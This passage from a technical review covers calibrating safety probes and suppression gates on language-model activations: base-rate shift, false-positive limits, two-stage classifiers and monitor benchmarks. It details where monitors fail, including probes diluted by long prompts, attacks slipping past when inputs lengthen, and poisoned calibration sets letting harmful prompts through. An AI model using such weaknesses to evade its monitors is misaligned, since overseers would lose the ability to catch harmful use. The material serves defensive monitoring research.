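| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request contributes almost nothing to the score of a very long prompt. An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, but it still diluted the signal. MultiMax probes take the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions, called heads. This prevents dilution, but a few of nearly a million tokens are likely to score high by chance, which may be why the MultiMax version flagged most of the benign traffic.

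The first three probes perform similarly on short inputs, but on the same long traffic a developer would get estimates of about zero or 91%, depending on the probe. The developer could at least tell from the negative estimates that something was wrong, but might mistake the 91% for a wave of attacks.

Rolling attention, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Its error rates changed much less, even though it was trained only on short inputs. An attention probe trained on both short and long inputs missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign inputs, but training it cost 22 times as much. A probe's design can therefore protect it against a change that developers expect, such as longer inputs.

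Rolling attention did less well on benign inputs that resemble attacks. It flagged 6.7% of short cybersecurity questions of this kind, almost ten times the rate for other short benign prompts, and 11.5% of benign multi-turn conversations about security. If a coding assistant became popular with security teams, rolling attention would raise more false alarms even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

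### What reweighting can repair

The prior correction is a form of reweighting because it changes how much each class counts but not the inputs within it. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a shift that reweighting can repair with one it can't. They studied classifiers that identify what a user wants from an assistant, each with a gate that accepts an answer only if it is likely to be correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of requests with an accepted answer. The target precision was 90%.

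In the first kind of shift, more requests were out of scope, meaning that they matched none of the classifier's intents. When the share of these requests rose from 6.25% in the original data to 30%, the precision of an unchanged gate was only 0.753. Reweighting with the true proportions, a correction designed for this kind of shift, raised precision to 0.935 but reduced coverage to 0.455, leaving more than half of the requests unanswered. With estimated weights, coverage was 0.687, but precision was 0.867, which missed the target.

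For the second kind of shift, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned some of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting compares how common each kind of input is before and after a shift, so it could not detect this change. At 5% severity, recalibrating on freshly labelled data gave a precision of 0.913 and a coverage of 0.517. At 10%, the recalibrated gate accepted nothing.

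Such a change is also slow to detect. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks, and the gate kept accepting wrong answers in the meantime.

These gates guard intent classifiers, and the researchers created the second shift artificially. But a suppression gate can face the same problem, because its only input is a score. Suppose half the people who send harmful requests leave a service, and security professionals take their place, sending just as many legitimate requests with the same scores. The distribution of scores stays the same while the base rate halves. No method that uses only unlabelled scores can detect this, however much traffic the service gets.

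### Telling the causes apart

The easiest check is the test described earlier for a change in the gate's outputs. But Lipton and colleagues point out that this test can also detect other kinds of shift, so a positive result shows that something has changed but not what.

A second check compares base-rate estimates at different thresholds. Under label shift, every threshold gives the same estimate apart from sampling error. In the toy gate, benign inputs score around 1.4 and concept inputs around 6.4. Suppose 1% of inputs contain the concept and another 10% are look-alikes that score around 3.9, with a standard deviation of 2 for all three groups. The formula then gives a base rate of 6.0% at a threshold of 3.9 and 2.2% at a threshold of 7.58. This disagreement shows that the traffic isn't a mixture of the two calibration classes. If the look-alikes scored around 6.4 instead, both thresholds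 would give 11%, and the check would miss the problem.

If the developer has labelled look-alikes, they can treat them as a third class with its own flag rates. The two thresholds then give two equations for two unknowns, the shares of concept inputs and look-alikes. Solving them in this example returns the true values of 1% and 10%. This method fails if the look-alikes score exactly like the concept inputs, and it assumes that future look-alikes resemble the labelled ones.

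Labels from deployment are more reliable. In the example with the Llama probe, 76% of firings are correct if toxic inputs have increased, but only 15% are correct if look-alikes have increased instead. Labelling 50 random firings would distinguish these cases, since the sampling error is about 5 or 6 percentage points. However, this check doesn't detect concept inputs that the probe misses. If attackers switched from short prompts to long ones, the linear Gemini probe would fire on fewer attacks, and the developer could wrongly conclude that there were fewer attacks.

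To see both kinds of error, the developer needs labels for a random sample that includes inputs the gate didn't flag. If the scores within each class look the same as they did in calibration, label shift is plausible. With 2,000 random inputs, the rise in look-alikes would be easy to see, because the Llama probe's false positive rate would be 3.3% instead of 1%. Changes in the concept class are harder to detect when the concept is rare. At a base rate of 1%, the sample would contain only about 20 concept inputs, so the estimated true positive rate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

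Developers can also collect more labels at high scores, where concept inputs are easier to find, and weight the results to match the traffic. This gives more precise estimates for the concept inputs that the gate scores highly, but it doesn't help with those that score like ordinary traffic, which are the ones a gate misses after a change in wording or length.

Splitting traffic into groups relaxes the assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the share of each class to change within groups, such as age groups of patients, as long as inputs with the same class and group keep the same distribution. For a suppression gate, the groups could be topics, languages or ranges of input length, each with its own measured error rates. With separate error rates for long inputs, the formula would no longer return 91% for the MultiMax probe. But each group needs its own labelled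 examples, and the most unusual groups are likely to have the fewest. Splitting also can't reveal a change inside a group, such as legitimate malware analysis replacing requests for working malware within the cybersecurity topic.

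## How should suppression be set and tested for a rare or common behaviour?

For a rare behaviour, a developer can limit how often the gate may fire on realistic benign traffic, then use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit, instead of the threshold with the best F1 score on balanced data. AI companies already set thresholds in similar ways for systems that screen chatbot traffic for dangerous requests. Those systems detect and block requests rather than edit activations, but setting a suppression gate's threshold involves the same choice.

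### False-alarm limits in practice

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system Anthropic developed to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To compare probes with separate classifier models, they set each threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. At that setting, about 1.4% of known jailbreaks got past the best probe.

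Such a limit holds only for similar traffic. At the same setting, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so a company that serves laboratories would need to check the limit on laboratory traffic.

The 0.1% limit also counts all refusals, including correct ones. This hardly matters for weapons requests, which are presumably very rare in WildChat. But if 1% of inputs contained the concept, a gate that may fire on only 0.1% of traffic could catch at most a tenth of them. Unless the concept is very rare, the limit should therefore apply to inputs the developer knows are benign.

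Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind weight the errors instead of fixing a limit. Their formula gives false alarms on ordinary benign prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks 2. Their reasons are that attacks are very rare and that an occasional false alarm on a look-alike is acceptable. Under the rule described earlier for weighing errors, a ratio of 50 to 5 suits a base rate of 0.1% if missing an attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt.

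The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it because too many attacks got through. For one probe, the higher weight came with an increase in the false positive rate on ordinary prompts from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a decrease in the share of short attacks missed from 17.6% to 11.4%. They also tried hard cutoffs for the false positive rate, but found the results confusing because the score jumped at the cutoff.

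### How low must the false positive rate be?

The right limit depends on the base rate. If $P$ is the lowest acceptable precision, solving the precision formula for the false positive rate gives

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\frac{\pi\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)\,P}.$$

With a true positive rate of 80% and a precision of 50%, the limit on the false positive rate is 0.81% at a base rate of 1% and 0.08% at a base rate of 0.1%.

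To confirm such a limit, the developer needs enough benign examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a standard formula for the minimum:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit and $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence. If the gate doesn't fire on any of $n$ independent benign examples, the developer can conclude with that confidence that its false positive rate is below $\alpha$. The table assumes a true positive rate of 80% and a confidence of 95%.

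| Base rate | Highest FPR for 50% precision | Benign examples needed | Highest FPR for 90% precision | Benign examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 33 | 0.99% | 300 |
| 1% | 0.81% | 370 | 0.09% | 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 3,750 | 0.009% | 33,700 |

These sample sizes are minimums, and a good gate can easily fail a test this small. A gate with a true false positive rate of 0.04%, half the limit in the last row, would have only about a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no false firings on 3,750 benign examples. With 25,000 examples, the developer could allow up to 12 false firings at the same confidence, and this gate would pass about 79% of the time.

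In Gao's test of AI agents that operate business software, an activation monitor had an AUC of 0.874, but the calibration procedure set no threshold because the data contained only 23 independent benign tasks. Even a 10% limit on false positives requires 29.

Even with enough calibration examples, a threshold can still miss its target if deployment differs from calibration. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, Gao set a threshold to keep false alarms below 10%, but the threshold produced false alarms in 18.7% of the relevant test cases.

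False alarms also add up when a gate checks the same conversation repeatedly. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. A gate that checks every token, with a false positive rate of 0.08% per token, would fire at least once in 33% of benign 500-token replies if the firings were independent. Real firings probably cluster, which lowers that figure. If a single firing can change the rest of the reply, the false positive limit should apply to whole replies or conversations.

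### What a strict threshold costs

A strict threshold can miss more than half of the inputs that contain the concept. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical problems. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. At these rates, the probe's precision would be 30% at a base rate of 1% and 4% at a base rate of 0.1%.

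McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false positives directly affect users. False positives from an ungraded suppression gate do affect users directly, because the gate edits a reply every time it fires, although users may tolerate a mild edit much better than a refusal.

A small calibration set also leads to more missed detections. Gao's best monitor for high-stakes inputs had a test AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those inputs at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. It fired on just 0.7% of the benign test inputs. The threshold had to be very high because there were only 69 benign calibration examples, and more examples would probably have allowed a lower one.

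Labelled examples from deployment can improve the probe itself. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kinds of data used in testing, half of them high-stakes, raised the average AUC. With more examples, the probes outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter language model. But at a base rate of 1%, finding 16 positives would mean labelling about 1,600 randomly chosen conversations. Refitting only the threshold takes fewer labels, as in the repair with eight labelled videos.

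### Comparing gates fairly

Any gate catches more if it fires more often, so two gates can be compared fairly only at the same false positive rate. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) applied this rule to monitors for 15 language models, setting each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the model itself refused. Monitors that read activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

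Part of that gain was an artefact of how the researchers detected refusals. They searched for standard phrases, which missed replies that hedged or refused in other words. A suppression gate can similarly look useful when it fires on prompts that the model would have handled well anyway, so every comparison should include the unedited model.

If the goal is refusal, a fixed refusal message is another useful baseline. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used a detector to decide when to steer a model towards refusal. Steering worked no better as a defence than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired. Both methods refused nearly half of a set of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Steering is more useful for changing an answer, for example to make it less flattering, than for blocking it.

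### Two-stage gates

A second, slower classifier can reduce false alarms without running on all traffic. In Anthropic's final system, a linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each conversation and passes suspicious cases to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted combination of the two scores. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a further check.

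Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about 40 times less computation than running one of their earlier classifiers on every conversation, and about 8 times less than a two-stage system whose first stage was a small language model.

This two-stage design suits rare concepts. For example, suppose the base rate is 0.1%, the first stage fires on 95% of concept inputs and 5% of benign ones, and the second stage confirms 85% of the concept inputs it receives and 1.5% of the benign ones.

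| Per 100,000 inputs | Concept inputs | Benign inputs | Share that contain the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by the first stage | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Confirmed by the second stage | 81 | 75 | 52% |

The two stages together have a false positive rate of 0.075%, within the 0.08% limit, though neither comes close to it alone. The second stage runs on about 5% of inputs. At a base rate of 90%, the first stage would send 86% of inputs to the second, so it would save little computation.

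As with GAPS behind a first gate, the developer has to calibrate the second stage on the inputs that the first stage sends to it. The design also works better if the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The system classifies a prompt as benign if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the system passes the prompt to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the system had a lower test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

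The rule for choosing uncertain cases can depend on balanced data. McKenzie and colleagues send the inputs whose scores are closest to the median to a slower model. Their test sets are half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the median lies between the two classes. If only 1% of inputs were high-stakes, the median input would be an ordinary low-stakes one, and the same rule would waste the slower model on easy cases. Setting thresholds from labelled data avoids this problem.

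A suppression method could use the same two-stage design, but the second check takes time, so the developer would have to either delay the reply or start it unedited and switch the edit on partway through.

### Training a gate with few positive examples

Even a careful threshold can't make up for a gate that ranks inputs badly, and ranking is hard to learn from a few positive examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that with 1 to 10 positives, training on many negatives gave a higher average AUC than balanced training. The study also measured the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate, which matters more than AUC for a rare concept.

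| Test | Extra positives caught, 1–10 training positives | Extra positives caught, 50–150 training positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +9.3 points | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers (MASK) | +3.4 points | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | −3.1 points | −5.9 points |

In the last row, the extra negatives were all emails, and they seem to have made the probes slightly worse at catching spam in text messages. Negatives from the actual deployment would be safer than a large set from another source.

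For most of the probes, the researchers also weighted the training examples so that both classes counted equally. The scores of those probes therefore correspond to a base rate of about 50%, even when negatives vastly outnumber positives. A developer who uses this method still needs to set the threshold on benign examples kept out of training.

Synthetic positives can help too. In the spam test, using a language model to double the number of positives raised the share caught by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Using it to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the language model's writing style.

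### Which measures show the base rate?

AUC and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) don't change with the base rate under label shift, so they are useful for comparing probes but can't show how many needless edits a gate will make. Developers can estimate that from precision if they calculate it at the deployment base rate.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict an AI agent's unethical actions from its early, harmless-looking steps. It reports both F1 on paired ethical and unethical examples and precision at a base rate of 8%, which is roughly the share of malicious queries in datasets of real chatbot use.

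| Monitor | F1 on paired data | Unethical cases missed | Precision at a base rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |

Gemma 3 27B has the best F1 score of these four but the lowest precision, because it flags about 14% of the ethical cases. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would fall to about 6%. GPT-5.4 made no false alarms, but the benchmark is too small to show that its false positive rate would be close to zero in deployment. Even if it flagged none of 1,000 ethical cases, its false positive rate could be 0.3%, and its precision at a base rate of 0.1% could be as low as 19%.

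Choosing a probe by AUC can also be a mistake. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false positive rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow a 10% false positive rate, it caught 81.1% of positives instead of 77.8% and produced fewer false positives.

Accuracy and F1 change with the base rate, which matters when they are used to choose a threshold. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method that steers models from flat refusals towards constructive alternatives, opens its gate when a score is above zero. This threshold had the best accuracy and F1 of those tested, while lower ones had higher recall but poor precision. With a different mix of inputs, another threshold might have scored best.

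Developers rarely know the base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the inputs checked. Limiting an edit against sycophancy to guidance conversations would similarly raise the base rate of sycophancy among the inputs edited.

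A suppression test should also report how many benign replies the edit makes worse and how much of the behaviour remains, both per 100,000 inputs at the expected base rate.

### When the behaviour is common

If 90% of inputs contain the concept, a gate that fires on everything already has a precision of 90%, and missed inputs become the main problem. The developer can then set a limit on misses instead. If at least half of the inputs that the gate leaves alone should be benign, the miss rate can be at most

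$$(1-\mathrm{FPR})\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With a false positive rate of 20% and a base rate of 90%, the limit on the gate's miss rate is 8.9%. The developer would lower the threshold until the gate met that limit. Confirming this would require many labelled inputs that contain the concept, which are easy to find when the concept is common.

At some point the gate is no longer worth having. With $B$ and $C$ as the edit's average benefit and harm, as in the net-benefit formula, editing everything is better than using the gate if

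$$\frac{C}{B} < \frac{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR})}.$$

The harm depends heavily on the type of benign input. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, ungated steering of Llama 3.1 8B raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 43.0% to 61.0%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 61.6% to 59.8%, but accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 48.7% to 15.8%.

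If a point on each test counts equally, $C/B$ is 0.1 when the benign inputs resemble MMLU and 1.8 when they resemble GSM8K. Editing every input would then be better than using a gate that fires on 80% of concept inputs and 2% of benign ones only if the base rate were above about 33% with MMLU-like benign inputs, or about 90% with GSM8K-like ones.

Retraining becomes more attractive when the edit would be on nearly all the time, because the edit's side effects would then appear in almost every conversation. Earlier work reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also found that steering strongly affects some inputs but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. If the behaviour is common, those failures affect many users, but there are also plenty of examples to train on. For a developer who can't retrain the model, or needs a quick fix, a low threshold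 or an ungated edit may still be the best option.

A gate that stays in use after the model is retrained needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the underlying model. They had set the thresholds for a false positive rate of 1%. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose to 15.1%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who monitored only AUC would have missed the increase in false positives.

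Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts needed no new labels and brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first half of the study. The stored prompts need protection, because when the researchers replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the reset gate caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A developer could instead set the new threshold so that the gate fires on the same share of live traffic as before, but that threshold will be too low if retraining has made the behaviour less common, as intended.
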